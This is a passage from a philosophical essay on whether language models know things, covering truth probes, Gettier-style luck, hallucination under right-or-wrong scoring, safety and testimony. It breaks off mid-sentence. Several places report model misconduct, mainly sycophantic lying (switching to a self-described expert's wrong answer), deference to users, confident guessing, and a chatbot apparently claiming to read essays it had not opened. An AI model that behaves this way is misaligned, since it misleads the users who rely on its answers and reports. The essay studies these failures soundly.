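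Probes trained on easier statements also did poorly on harder ones. A model that has information about where Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing and Dortmund are should be able to work out that exactly two of them are in Germany. A probe trained on such counting statements scored 0.82 on them, but one trained on an easier version with two cities scored only 0.57. Probes trained on sums with two operations scored below 0.65 on sums with three. The pattern that marked truth also changed almost completely when the researchers put "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement.

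These results do not establish that the models had no beliefs about the harder statements. Poulis and colleagues did not check how the models answered, and they examined only the last token of each statement, using probes that detect linear patterns. The largest model had about nine billion weights, far fewer than leading systems. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) also questions whether every model has a consistent pattern for truth, but reports that truth probes generalise well. Poulis and colleagues say that paper's results were stronger for simple logical changes to a statement than for varied sets of questions.

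In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, on five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, facts within fiction, and ethics. A probe trained on one kind usually worked on the others, which supports the condition that the signal should work across subjects. But these probes were close to chance, at about 0.55, on what the researchers call sycophantic lying. To produce examples of it, they asked the model a science question, then asked again after a user had claimed to be an expert and given a different answer. They kept the cases in which the model switched to the user's answer.

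Ying and colleagues treat the model's first answer as its true belief and the second as a lie. But a person who changes her answer after hearing from someone with a doctorate in mathematics may have changed her mind. If the model's internal assessment had also changed, a probe that found no lie would have been right. When they trained a probe on all their data together, it worked well on every case, including these, so the model's states contain some relevant information. However, that information could mark either a lie or a change of mind.

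Ying and colleagues tested whether a model uses such signals by altering the hidden states of a smaller Llama model as it processed 1,024 factual questions. They measured the ratio of the probability of the right answer to that of a plausible wrong one. On average, strengthening the signals specific to one subject raised this ratio by about 5%, while strengthening the general signal lowered it by about 7%. The model may therefore contain a general pattern that correlates with truth but does little to make its answers true. They acknowledge that the effects were modest and that another model generated most of their test statements.

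Most of these probes sort every statement into true or false, but a model may not have learned whether a given statement is true. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) therefore adds a third category for statements the model has no knowledge about. For the second chatbot, claims about the year belonged in this category before it gave its answer.

### Belief or category error

Whether these internal states are beliefs depends partly on what beliefs are. On a functional account, a state of a brain or a computer is a belief because of what it does, such as carrying information about the world and guiding what the system says and infers. Millière and Buckner add that the state must be capable of error, so it must have the function of representing facts. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a model's states can acquire this function when developers train the model to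 give factually accurate answers.

Simon Goldstein and Levinstein think there is good evidence that models represent the world, but doubt that these representations are full beliefs, because a model's answers can change so much with the prompt. David Chalmers prefers to look for "generalized" attitudes, which share some but not all features of human beliefs. Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street doubt that researchers can measure a model's degrees of belief at all. One difficulty is that the probability of a token is not the probability of a claim. A model might give "1998" a low probability as the first word of its answer only because the answer is more likely to begin with "In" or "Regulators".

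Krzanowski and Lipińska (2026), in *The Epistemological AI Turn*, think the whole enterprise rests on a category mistake, which is to apply a concept to the wrong kind of thing, as when someone asks what colour Tuesday is. They start from the definition of knowledge as justified true belief and argue that models satisfy none of its three parts:

- Belief is a mental state in which someone accepts a claim as true, and models have no mental states.
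- Justification requires reasons for accepting a claim, whereas a model's written reasoning at most describes how it formed an answer.
- Truth requires a connection with reality, whereas models only reproduce correlations in text and do not seek the truth.

The argument about truth fails because, in the definition, truth is a property of the claim, not an ability of the knower. "The medicine won approval in 1998" is true because regulators approved the medicine that year, whoever or whatever produces the sentence. A model's lack of interest in the truth cannot make a correct output false, though it might prevent the model from having justified beliefs.

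Krzanowski and Lipińska's argument about justification has some force against Fierro and colleagues, who accept as justification a rationale that may not have produced the answer, but less against accounts on which a reliable process can justify a belief even if the believer cannot give reasons. They concede that reliabilism "opens the door" to knowledge in animals and machines, but treat alternatives to justified true belief as beyond the scope of their paper. Their conclusion therefore holds at most for one definition of knowledge, which many philosophers have abandoned since Gettier.

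The remaining condition for knowledge is belief. Krzanowski and Lipińska allow that some animals have beliefs, so they cannot require human language or human reflection. Their main reason for denying that a model's internal states could be beliefs is that models work by statistical correlation. But this describes how training shapes a model and leaves open what the resulting states do, as Millière and Buckner argue about the claim that models only predict tokens. Krzanowski and Lipińska also think that future AI might eventually meet the standard of justified true belief. If so, being a machine does not disqualify a system, and one has to examine what current models lack.

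A better objection is that the states researchers have found are too unstable and too poorly connected to be beliefs. The failures on counting and the effects of wording give this some support. The evidence for belief-like states is better for simple, well-documented facts, such as an approval year that appears in hundreds of documents. A functionalist can reasonably say that the first chatbot has a belief-like state about that year, and a reliabilist can add that this state amounts to knowledge if the model's recall of such facts is reliable enough. Someone who thinks that belief requires consciousness will reject both claims, whatever probes find.

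Krzanowski and Lipińska propose the term "knowledgeS", short for simulated knowledge, for what models have instead of knowledge. They apply it both to models' outputs and to the statistical associations behind them, and they ask what anyone would gain by redefining belief and justification to fit machines. One gain is that we can use the redefined terms to distinguish the recalled year from the guessed one. The term "knowledgeS" applies equally to both, because both answers are fluent outputs that rest on statistical associations.

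## When a true output is right only by luck

Hardly anyone would say that the chatbot that guessed the medicine's approval year knew it, because it was right only by luck. Some critics go further and hold that everything true a chatbot produces is right by luck. The philosophers Hunter Kallay and Kristina Gehrman wrote in VentureBeat that "true AI content is one big Gettier case". A Gettier case is a justified belief that is true by luck.

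Kallay and Gehrman compare people who believe a model's output to Dharmottara's traveller, who runs towards a mirage and finds water there under a rock. If developers trained the model on good texts, its output is probably true, and evidence for it probably exists somewhere in those texts. But Kallay and Gehrman think this evidence has no influence on the output, just as the hidden water had no influence on the mirage. They conclude that anyone who believes a true output is, like the traveller, right only by luck.

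The mirage comparison seems wrong about recall, since the first chatbot would have given a different year if its training documents had, whereas the mirage would have looked the same if the water under the rock had dried up. The comparison is even less convincing for a Lean proof, because the model's output contains the steps that support the theorem. Kallay and Gehrman also accept that outputs are quite likely to be true, which fits badly with the mirage. The traveller is lucky because mirages are very poor guides to water. If most mirages in some desert had water under them, people would look for the connection, and once they found it they could sensibly follow mirages.

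Another problem with the claim is that a Gettier case requires justification. In an example from the encyclopedia article *Epistemic Luck*, a dealer asks Dylan to name the top card of a shuffled deck. Dylan likes jacks, so he guesses the jack of hearts, and he is right. He had a 1 in 32 chance. Dylan had no justification for his guess, so this is not a Gettier case, and neither is a model's bare guess. Kallay and Gehrman say that a model's explanations are no justification at all. If they are right, a model's true outputs are closer to Dylan's guess than to Gettier's examples.

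If the chatbot has usually been right before, the reader may be justified in believing the year it guessed. Her belief is then justified but true only by luck, which makes it a Gettier case even though the chatbot's guess was not one.

### Where the luck comes in

To apply these ideas to a model, we have to decide what would count as justification for it. The reliabilist answer is the least demanding, since it requires only a process that gives mostly true answers.

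In *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, Vandenburgh (2023) distinguishes luck in the environment from luck in the process. Someone who reads 8:14 from a stopped clock at 8:14 uses a good method in a bad environment. When a program detects Covid partly from the space above a patient's shoulders, the luck is in the process. The program learned to do this because its training images of infected and healthy patients came from different collections.

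Suppose a chatbot correctly recalls the year a medicine was approved but cites a journal article that does not exist. The model was not right about the year by luck, since it invented only the reference. A reader who believes the year because of the reference is right only by luck, and she is in a Gettier case if it was reasonable for her to accept the reference. If she also has good evidence that the chatbot is accurate about such medicines, she can keep her belief without the reference. *Epistemic Luck* has a similar example. Smith believes that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Jones has sold the Ford, but Smith is sitting with Brown in a Barcelona café, so Smith still knows that the claim is true.

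Errors can cancel out. The medicine's market protection lasted ten years and ended in 2008. If the model misreads these figures as eleven years and 2009, it still correctly calculates that protection began in 1998. Misreading documents doesn't usually produce true answers, so this is more like a lucky guess than a Gettier case. But suppose the model correctly read the wrong figures from two normally accurate pages, each of which contained a misprint. It would then have reasoned well from false premises that it had good grounds to accept, much as Smith did with the coins. In either version, a reader who checked the subtraction would find nothing wrong, so she could be in a Gettier case.

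But being right with a wrong explanation is not always luck. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) describes an AI system that recommended vectorization, which lets a processor handle several numbers at once, to speed up a program called jacobi-2d. The system predicted that this would reduce cache misses, which are delays while the processor fetches data from slower memory. The program did run faster, but for a different reason. The paper compares this to a Gettier case, but the comparison works only if the system recommended vectorization because of that prediction. It may instead have recommended vectorization because its training text showed that the technique often speeds up such programs, which would be a decent reason. Similarly, doctors were not just lucky when aspirin brought down a fever, even though they prescribed it for decades before anyone discovered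 how it worked.

An outdated claim can become true again. Suppose the training documents give the medicine's price as €12. After training, the price rises to €15 and later falls back to €12, and a chatbot without search answers "€12". As with the stopped clock, the answer is right by luck, because the price happened to return to its old level. If the prices the chatbot recalls are usually right, this is a Gettier case for both the model and the reader. If the government had instead fixed the price at €12 for twenty years, the same answer would involve hardly any luck.

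The luck may also lie in a source. Suppose a chatbot copies a medicine's approval year, 1998, from a health website whose writer looked up the wrong medicine, which was also approved in 1998. The model copied accurately from a site that is usually right, and the reader followed a link that works, so this is again a Gettier case for both model and reader. Opening the link would have exposed the invented journal article, but it doesn't help here because the page does give 1998. The regulator's record wouldn't expose the writer's mistake either, but it would give the reader a much better reason for the same belief.

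### Why models guess

Training encourages guessing, which is one of these kinds of luck. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A student who doesn't know the answer should always guess, since a small chance of a point is better than none. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine grade answers only as right or wrong, and one gives some credit for "I don't know". The researchers also asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

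Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target, t, in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If the model's chance of being right is p, its average score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. With a target of 90%, the penalty is nine points. A model with a 60% chance of being right would then average 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3 points by answering, so it would do better to admit that it doesn't know.

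Scoring helps explain why guessing survives the later stages of training. Pretraining produces errors of its own, even when every training document is correct. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) gave an early version of this result, and Kalai and colleagues extend it to cover prompts and the answer "I don't know". They assume that:

- each question has one right answer, which is random and independent of the answers to other questions, so no pattern helps;
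- the training text contains only right answers and "I don't know";
- there is only one way to write each answer;
- the model faces the same mix of questions as the training text.

Let N be the number of training examples, and let sr, the singleton rate, be the number of questions that the training text answers exactly once, divided by N. With a probability of at least 99%, the model's error rate, err, then satisfies

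err ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where m is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question. The last term, δ, measures a kind of miscalibration. Consider all the answers to which the model gives a probability above 1/m. δ is the difference between their share of the model's own output and their share of the training text. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because a large δ would mean that simply rescaling the model's probabilities could improve its predictions.

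The theorem uses questions that the training text answers only once because their number indicates how many it never answers. This idea comes from Alan Turing. Suppose a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 20 of them are the only ones of their species in her notebook. The chance that her next bird will belong to a species she hasn't recorded is about 20%.

Suppose a model's training text contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. The singleton rate is then 0.20. Each person has 364 possible wrong birthdays, so 2/m is about 0.005, and the term with N is about 0.015. If δ is zero, the model will get at least 18% of birthdays wrong. With only 10,000 statements and the same singleton rate, the term with N would be about 0.90, and the theorem would give no useful lower bound on the error rate.

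These figures also give a rough idea of how many true answers are lucky. Suppose people ask this model for 100,000 birthdays, and it gets the 80,000 it has seen right and guesses the other 20,000 at random. About 55 of the guesses will be right, which is less than 0.1% of all its true answers. Approval years are easier to guess. If the model could narrow each unknown year to four equally likely candidates, about 5,000 of 20,000 guesses would be right, or about 6% of its true answers. Even then, it would be wrong to call all its true answers lucky.

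The theorem does not apply directly to approval years, because similar medicines provide a pattern. It covers base models that imitate their training text closely, so it applies less to finished chatbots than the title of the 2023 paper suggests. A system that looked up answers in a database and otherwise produced "I don't know" would make no such errors, so Kalai and colleagues hold that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models.

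### Testing an answer for safety

A guess is unsafe because the same way of answering could easily have produced a false answer. To make this precise, let w be the actual world, d(w, w′) the distance between w and a possible world w′, and ε the limit within which worlds count as close. Then:

A method's answer to a question is safe if and only if, in every sufficiently similar possible world where someone uses that method to answer the same question, the method gives an answer that is true in that world.

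Vandenburgh uses the same notion of distance but considers only worlds where the belief stays the same. The wider definition is better for dates, as the guess of 1998 showed. In *Beware of Safety*, Piller (2019) gives a reason to prefer something like the wider definition. Piller thinks the safety of a particular true belief serves no purpose, and that people want to be safe from error themselves, so that they can get the right answer whatever it is.

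Philosophers also disagree about how many possible worlds a true belief must be false in to count as lucky. *Epistemic Luck* explains that Mark Heller counts a true belief as lucky if it is false in even one of the relevant worlds. On Duncan Pritchard's 2005 account, it is lucky only if it is false in most of the nearby worlds where the person forms it in the same way.

Anyone can ask a chatbot the same question again or reword it, whereas nobody can observe another possible world. The invented counts below show how often a chatbot might give the correct year, 1998, in 20 attempts.

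| Medicine | Same wording | Different wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Well documented | 20 | 19 |
| Obscure, with several years about equally likely | 6 | 5 |
| Obscure, with a wording that happens to favour 1998 | 20 | 7 |

In the bottom row, the guess looks as reliable as recall until someone rewords the question. The well-documented medicine would fail a test that allowed no errors, although one error in 40 attempts hardly seems enough to rule out knowledge. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) also has to set how many errors to allow. It interferes with a model's reasoning, restarts it eight times, and checks whether at least one, at least five or all eight attempts reach the right answer. The paper relies mainly on the threshold of five, since a single wrong answer may be due to chance in the sampling.

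Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, treat different contexts as samples from different worlds. They put a neutral sentence before a question and measured how much the answers changed. Before asking what EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019, for example, they added that an artist might release an EP in any year of their career. They tested how well this stability distinguished right answers from wrong ones in 16 models, using AUROC, on which 0.5 is chance. On short factual questions, their test scored 0.82, compared with 0.79 for repeating the question, 0.77 for rewording it and 0.49 for asking the model for its confidence. On school statistics questions, their test scored only 0.60.

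A model can also give the same correct answer many times and still abandon it when the context is misleading. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, found 995 questions that a Qwen model answered correctly in all of 30 attempts. When they added misleading context, its accuracy fell to 33.8%. For instance, the model correctly named Marcelo Viana as a vice-president of the International Mathematical Union until other AI agents in the conversation agreed on a different Brazilian mathematician. Answers were more stable when the model could also answer related questions. With a single piece of interference, another Qwen model's accuracy fell by 11.3% on facts whose related questions it mostly got right, compared with 22.6% on facts where it often got them wrong. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that two judgments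 with about the same support can differ greatly in how fragile they are.

All these tests change the input or the sampling but not the facts. A stopped clock would pass because it always shows 8:14, and so would the chatbot that recalled the old price of €12. To detect luck in the environment, a tester would have to change the facts, or at least the chatbot's access to them. For example, she could give the chatbot a copy of the regulator's page with a different year on it and see whether the answer changed.

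### Whether beliefs based on AI are mostly unsafe

Nikolaj Pedersen argued at the UC Irvine conference in February 2026 that many true beliefs based on AI are not knowledge because they violate safety. Pedersen's evidence came from image classifiers, which are programs that label pictures. Changing a few pixels, too slightly for a person to notice, can make a classifier give an absurd answer. If such a small change would have turned a correct answer into an absurd one, a belief based on that answer could apparently have been false very easily. In an earlier talk, *AI as a pathway to knowledge?* (2025), Pedersen argued that reliability and truth are not enough. People who rely on AI use its outputs as inputs to their own beliefs, and Pedersen would add a condition that excludes highly inaccurate inputs.

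The argument depends on which cases count as close, and Vandenburgh shows that similarity between images is a poor guide to this. If a patient had stood a few centimetres to the left, nearly every pixel of the x-ray might have changed, though little else in the world would have. If a hacker had replaced a healthy patient's x-ray with a copy of an infected patient's, the copy would match the infected patient's x-ray in every pixel, despite large differences in the circumstances. Vandenburgh concludes that the mere possibility of an attack does not make a belief unsafe. Visitors to an ordinary zoo know they are looking at zebras, even though a trickster could paint mules to look like them.

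Attacks matter where they are likely, as they may be on social media. Ordinary changes in surroundings matter too. Vandenburgh imagines a Covid detector that mistakes SARS for Covid. In a hospital with many SARS patients, even its correct diagnoses of Covid are unsafe, because it could easily have been testing a patient with SARS.

For chatbots, everyday conversation supports Pedersen's conclusion better than altered pixels do. Users constantly reword questions, hint at the answers they expect or raise objections, so these cases are close by any reasonable standard, and the models that Sharma and colleagues tested often deferred to the user. Misleading agents like those in Xu and colleagues' experiment are a remote possibility for someone alone with a chatbot, but a close one in a system where several agents confer before answering.

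Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, concludes more generally that simply trusting generative AI never gives anyone knowledge. Pritchard accepts that these systems are reliable, meaning that they are usually right, but compares them to a parachute that opens 99% of the time but nearly fails each time. Nobody should trust such a parachute, even though it will probably open. Similarly, someone who concludes from the long odds alone that her lottery ticket has lost does not know that it has, but she can come to know it by reading the result in a respected newspaper. Pritchard's main evidence that chatbots are fragile is that they invent facts and sources, which the paper attributes to indifference to the truth.

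This evidence does not show that every correct answer could easily have been wrong. A chatbot may invent sources for an obscure medicine and still have almost no tendency to get a famous one wrong. A better comparison might be a shop with 99 sound parachutes and a torn one. A customer who picks at random could easily have picked the torn one, but a customer who can recognise a torn parachute is in no such danger. Likewise, Ben could tell which medicines were well documented and Ann could not. If Ben's method is to believe the chatbot only about well-documented medicines, his beliefs may be safe. Ann's method is to believe whatever it says about medicines, and that could easily have given her a false belief.

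However, one could make any true answer count as safe by describing the method narrowly enough, such as "believing the chatbot when it happens to be right". A sensible limit is to describe a method only by features that guide the person using it, which allows Ben's method but excludes this one. Bogardus rejects the safety condition, but its defenders can also use the distinction he draws in *Knowledge Under Threat* between being at risk just before forming a belief and forming it unsafely. Suppose a chatbot nearly guessed the approval year but searched instead and found it on the regulator's page. If its user believes the year because she has read the page, the earlier danger that the chatbot would guess does not make her belief unsafe.

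Pritchard's view is less severe in practice than it sounds, because people can still gain knowledge with a chatbot's help if they have independent support for its answers. The dispute is therefore over answers that people accept without checking. For those, Ben's ability to choose his questions seems to matter a lot.

### Inherited and live correction

If an answer is not lucky, something must connect it to the facts. Reynolds calls an output answerable to the extent that a mismatch with the facts can affect what a system produces, accepts or withdraws. The system includes the model and any records, tools and human reviewers in use. In Reynolds's example, the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead" is strongly answerable when it comes from a calibrated test whose logs and standards can expose a mistake. If a model produces the same sentence because such numbers are common in laboratory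 reports, it is weakly answerable, even if it is true.

The recalled approval year has inherited support from corrections that people made before training. But propagandists also revise their work, to persuade rather than to make it accurate, and a model can learn the results as thoroughly as it learns scientific literature. Training against a program that checks answers provides better inherited support, because the program tests whether an answer is correct rather than whether someone likes it. This still doesn't let the finished model detect a new mistake. Reynolds points out that a model that learned arithmetic with a checker can't determine whether a new answer is right.

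Live correction requires a current connection to the facts. On Reynolds's account, a chatbot that opens today's price list can correct itself about the medicine's price only if:

- the current price reaches it;
- it can detect that its answer differs from the list;
- the list does not merely repeat the chatbot's own mistake;
- the mismatch is specific enough to show what needs changing;
- the chatbot changes its answer in time.

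A system can have most of these and still fail. Reynolds imagines a thermometer with a monitor that correctly warns when it drifts, but everyone ignores the warnings. Search fails differently if its index is out of date, because the chatbot then consults a record of the wrong time. Asking a model the same question many times and taking the most common answer makes its answers more consistent but adds no new facts. A second model may not help much either if it tends to make the same mistakes. Reynolds therefore suggests measuring how often a checker repeats an error when the first model is wrong, and how often it objects to correct answers.

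How much live correction an answer needs depends on the question. The year regulators approved a medicine will never change, so good inherited support may be enough, but the medicine's price can change tomorrow. Even with live access, a chatbot can be right only by luck, for example if it copies today's version of a page whose writer looked up the wrong medicine but happened to give the right answer.

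Reynolds predicts from this account that a search tool should help a medical chatbot mainly with questions that guidelines or records can answer, and a measuring tool mainly with questions about a particular patient's condition. Finding that search helped equally with both kinds of question would count against the distinction between these kinds of support. So far Reynolds has tested the method of analysis only on simulated data, which cannot show whether the prediction is true.

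## Whether a hearer can learn from a source that neither knows nor vouches

Suppose a chatbot correctly states the year a medicine was approved, and not by luck. Some theories of testimony still imply that nobody can come to know the year by taking the chatbot's word for it. They hold that speakers can pass on only knowledge they already have, and many philosophers doubt that a language model knows anything.

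### The principle that the speaker must know

Robert Audi defended this idea in 1997, and many philosophers have found it obvious. Baggio, in *Counter-closure principles in the age of complex software systems*, treats it as one of a family of counter-closure principles. A closure principle carries knowledge forwards, so that someone who knows the premises of an argument and competently deduces the conclusion knows the conclusion too. A counter-closure principle works backwards, from the knowledge a person has gained to the knowledge it must have come from. The version for testimony is:

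If a hearer knows that p, and believes it solely because a speaker told her so, then the speaker knows that p.

The word "solely" excludes a reader who has also opened the regulator's page.

According to a similar principle about inference, nobody can know a conclusion solely by deducing it from something she does not know. Baggio rejects this principle because of an example from Ted Warfield. A man looks at his expensive watch and reasons that it is exactly 2:58 p.m., so he is not late for his 7 p.m. meeting. It is actually 2:57, so his premise is false, but he surely knows that he is not late. Baggio thinks the man knows this because he could have relied instead on a nearby truth, that it was about 2:58. Gettier's Smith had no similar truth to rely on once he learned that Jones would not get the job. At least some inferences can therefore produce knowledge from a premise that is not known,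 which raises the question of whether testimony can do the same.

### Stella and the chain behind her

Lackey's main counterexample is Stella, a creationist who teaches her class about evolution. Stella admits that her creationism rests on faith and that the evidence overwhelmingly favours evolution. She also thinks a teacher should present whatever the evidence best supports, so she keeps her own view to herself in class. If her pupils know what she tells them, the principle is false, since Stella cannot know something she does not believe.

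Carter and Nickel, in *On Testimony and Transmission*, compare Stella with eight-year-old Ian, whose father has laryngitis and a broken internet connection. Ian phones the provider and repeats the instructions to his father without understanding them, and his father gets the connection working. Defenders of the principle can reply that Ian is not testifying, because he only passes words along, as a voice-message machine would. They cannot say this about Stella, because she understands the claim and presents it as an expert.

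Paul Faulkner concedes that Stella does not know, but points out that somebody before her did. He therefore weakens the principle to require only that someone earlier in the chain of speakers knew. The weaker principle fits the chatbot that copied the year from the regulator's page, because the regulator's staff knew when they approved the medicine. It may also fit the one that recalled the year. It helps less with the chatbot that subtracted ten from 2008, since none of its sources had stated the approval year.

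Carter and Nickel respond with a case in which nobody who passes on a claim believes it. A religious foundation funds three brilliant and devout physicists, whose faith implies that a certain particle does not exist. One of them observes it. The other two repeat the experiment for the journal *Nature*, confirm the result and recommend publication. Stella reads the article and teaches her physics class that the particle exists. Neither she nor the physicists believe this, yet her pupils seem to learn it. The discovery is new, so Stella could not have got it from a textbook whose author knew it.

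Other defenders of the principle question what the pupils get from Stella:

- Audi poses a dilemma. If Stella would teach whatever her school required, true or false, her word is unsafe and the pupils do not know. If they have reason to think that the school requires only truths, they may know, but not purely from testimony. Carter and Nickel answer that by this standard hardly anything children learn in class would count as testimonial knowledge.
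- Sebastian Kletzl suggests that Stella's statement is short for "According to the biologists, ...", just as a lecturer on Plato may state Plato's claims without adding "Plato says". Stella does know what the biologists say. But pupils in a science lesson take her to be describing the world, and she does nothing to correct them.
- Tyler Burge holds that the chain as a whole can possess the knowledge even if no one in it does. Carter and Nickel find this dogmatic without an independent argument, because an instrument that displays its readings in ordinary sentences can also give its users knowledge, and nobody insists that the instrument knows anything.

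Audi's dilemma is the most relevant to chatbots, which produce whatever their training favours. A reader who has no idea whether that training favours truth is in the same position as pupils whose school might require its teachers to teach anything.

### A machine in Stella's place

Baggio extends the argument to AI with an imaginary medical system, HealthBot-X, which has no beliefs. For five years specialists have failed to explain Tom's muscle weakness and pain. His partner enters his symptoms, scans and medical history, and HealthBot-X suggests stiff-person syndrome, a rare neurological disorder, and recommends an antibody test. Tom's doctors accept the diagnosis, and treatment helps. Baggio argues that this case has the same structure as Stella's, and that if HealthBot-X taught her class, the pupils would learn just as much.

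The example is not ideal, because the doctors reviewed the system's reasons and could run the test. Baggio replies that they already had a basic understanding of Tom's condition from the output alone. But at that stage they seem to have had only a promising hypothesis. A better example is a reader who believes a recalled approval year without checking it.

The comparison also leaves out that Stella knows the evidence supports evolution and teaches it for that reason. Her case shows that a speaker need not believe the claim itself, but many of her other beliefs help keep her statements accurate. In a model with no beliefs, something else has to keep the statements accurate, such as the agreement of hundreds of documents or a program that repeats a subtraction.

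It is also unclear whether HealthBot-X testifies. Baggio argues that it can at least be subject to norms, because it can perform its function well or badly, as a heart can. But so can a thermometer, so by this standard every instrument could be a testifier. If we reject the standard and deny that HealthBot-X testifies, the case is not a counterexample to the principle, which is about testimony. But then the principle gives us no reason to deny that people can learn from chatbots, just as it gives us none to deny that they can learn from thermometers.

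### Three accounts of what the reader gets

Suppose a model has no beliefs and cannot vouch for its output, and a person reads in that output that the medicine was approved in 1998.

On the transmission account, a reader cannot get the model's knowledge, because it has none. Greco (2015), in *What is Transmission?*, reserves "transmission" for cases in which a speaker's knowledge relieves the hearer of the usual work of finding out. In other cases, Greco holds, people can still gain knowledge through testimony if they do more of the work themselves, as a used-car salesman's customer must. The model's reader is in the customer's position, unless the model merely passed on someone else's knowledge.

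On the assurance account, which Richard Moran and Edward Hinchman defended in 2005, the reader lacks what testimony normally provides, because the model has not assured her of anything. She may still have evidence, as Evelyn did when she overheard that the ice cream shop was open. But Evelyn overheard one person assuring another, and nobody has given an assurance here unless a company has authorised the chatbot to speak for it.

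Lackey's account is the only one of the three on which the model itself can give the reader testimonial knowledge. She rejects what she calls the belief view, on which speakers use sentences to pass on their beliefs. On her statement view, as Philosophy Now's *Learning from Words* describes it, hearers learn from what speakers say. Zimmerman (2008), in a review of *Learning from Words*, accepts her conclusion that people can learn from speakers who do not believe what they say, if the testimony is reliable, safe and sensitive and the hearer is not in a Gettier case. Testimony is sensitive if the speaker would not have given it had it been false, which is true of the recalled year but not of the guess.

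| How the chatbot got the year | Transmission | Assurance | Reliable statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Nothing from the model, though perhaps something from the people who wrote the documents | Evidence | Testimonial knowledge, if the model recalls such dates reliably |
| The regulator's page | The regulator's knowledge, which the chatbot carries as Ian carried the instructions | Evidence, and the regulator's assurance if she follows the link | Testimonial knowledge, if the model copies reliably |
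| Subtraction | New knowledge, if she has good reason to accept the result | Evidence, including a sum she can check | Testimonial knowledge, if the sources and the calculation are reliable |
| A guess | A true belief | A true belief | A true belief |

Lackey's account applies only if the output counts as testimony. Even hearer testimony requires an act of communication, so a philosopher who thinks that only minds communicate will call the reader's knowledge something else, perhaps Freiman's "AI-testimony". Whatever we call it, all three accounts can allow her to know the year in the first three cases, and none allows her to learn it from the guess. They differ over where the knowledge comes from and how much she has to contribute.

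### Whether trust needs positive reasons

DuVall (2026), in *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models*, uses two cases to introduce the dispute about the hearer's contribution. In the first, a friend with a long record of honesty and accuracy tells you that the main road is closed. In the second, you hear the same thing from a new neighbour you know nothing about. Reductionists hold that you may believe the friend but not the neighbour, because a hearer needs positive reasons to think a speaker reliable. They often trace this view to David Hume, who argued that we trust witnesses because we have found that their reports usually match the facts. Anti-reductionists hold that you may believe both, because you are entitled by default to accept what people tell you unless you have reason for doubt.

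According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony*, reductionists stress that speakers can deceive and that it seems irresponsible to believe just anyone. Their opponents reply that nobody has checked enough reports to support everything they accept from others, and that young children learn from adults long before they can assess anyone's reliability. Lackey takes a middle position, requiring both that the speaker's statement be reliable and that the hearer have some positive reason to accept it.

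A default entitlement to believe people does not seem to extend to models. If the entitlement rests on assurance, models do not qualify because they give none. If it rests on children's need to learn before they can judge, it does not cover an adult who could look up the answer elsewhere. Burge links the reliability of human testimony to the rational capacities that people use to understand one another. Models arguably inherit some of this reliability, because rational people wrote most of their training text, but later training can weaken the connection, for instance when raters reward confident answers. Even if some entitlement survives, readers lose it once they know how confidently chatbots guess.

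DuVall reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. A model can be a credible expert under the right conditions, DuVall argues, but a belief based only on its output is unjustified on reductionist, anti-reductionist and intermediate views of testimony. In DuVall's view, people can trust a model as they would an ordinary testifier only if they do a lot of work themselves.

### What record a reader could have

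Elizabeth Fricker, a reductionist, thinks a hearer should look for the best explanation of why the speaker said what she did, and should trust her only if that explanation includes her being sincere and competent. If a friend reports a flying saucer, for example, the hearer wonders whether the friend is joking or mistaken. With a chatbot, the hearer would ask whether it was recalling a well-documented year, guessing or simply agreeing with the user, instead of whether it was sincere.

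A reader can also test the chatbot. Suppose she checks ten approval years against regulators' records and finds all ten correct. A chatbot with a 26% error rate would still pass all ten checks about one time in twenty, since 0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05. By the usual statistical standard, her checks show only that the error rate is probably below 26%. To rule out an error rate of 5% or more by the same standard, she would need 59 correct answers in a row, because 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.05.

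These figures assume that her test questions resemble the ones she will ask later and that the company does not change the model in the meantime. Few people will look up 59 medicines, but researchers can put thousands of questions to a model and publish the results. In this respect, a model's record is easier to establish than that of a stranger who gives directions in the street. But a reader who relies on published results is trusting the researchers, so her reasons for believing the model include testimony from people.

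Hila (2024) argues in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* that knowledge takes more than reliability, because people must also understand the grounds for a claim or, failing that, assess the reliability of its source. Models pass on information whose grounds other people have worked out, and Hila worries that users who settle for correct answers will gradually stop understanding those grounds. A reader who has tested a chatbot on similar questions seems to meet the second part of this standard, but one who believes it because it sounds knowledgeable does not, even if every answer is right.

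### When a model describes itself

Independent checks are scarcest for statements models make about themselves. Some of these statements are easy to check. Researchers can measure how often a model is wrong when it outputs "I'm not sure", and logs can show whether ChatGPT opened the essays it told Amanda Guinzburg it was reading. But there is no record against which to check outputs such as "I find this problem interesting" or "I am not conscious".

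Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, looked instead at where such sentences come from. Šekrst gave the same forty test items to copies of two families of small open models, Pythia and OLMo 2, saved at 66 points in pretraining, and to later versions of OLMo 2. This produced about 90,000 continuations. Šekrst also counted relevant phrases in the training text. The phrase "as an AI language model" never occurs in the 383 billion tokens of Pythia's pretraining text. It occurs 0.28 times per billion tokens in a close stand-in for OLMo 2's pretraining text, but about 2,664 times per billion in the example conversations that developers later used to turn OLMo 2 into an assistant.

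The finished assistant's answers about consciousness depended heavily on the wording of the request. Šekrst sampled 25 answers to each of these:

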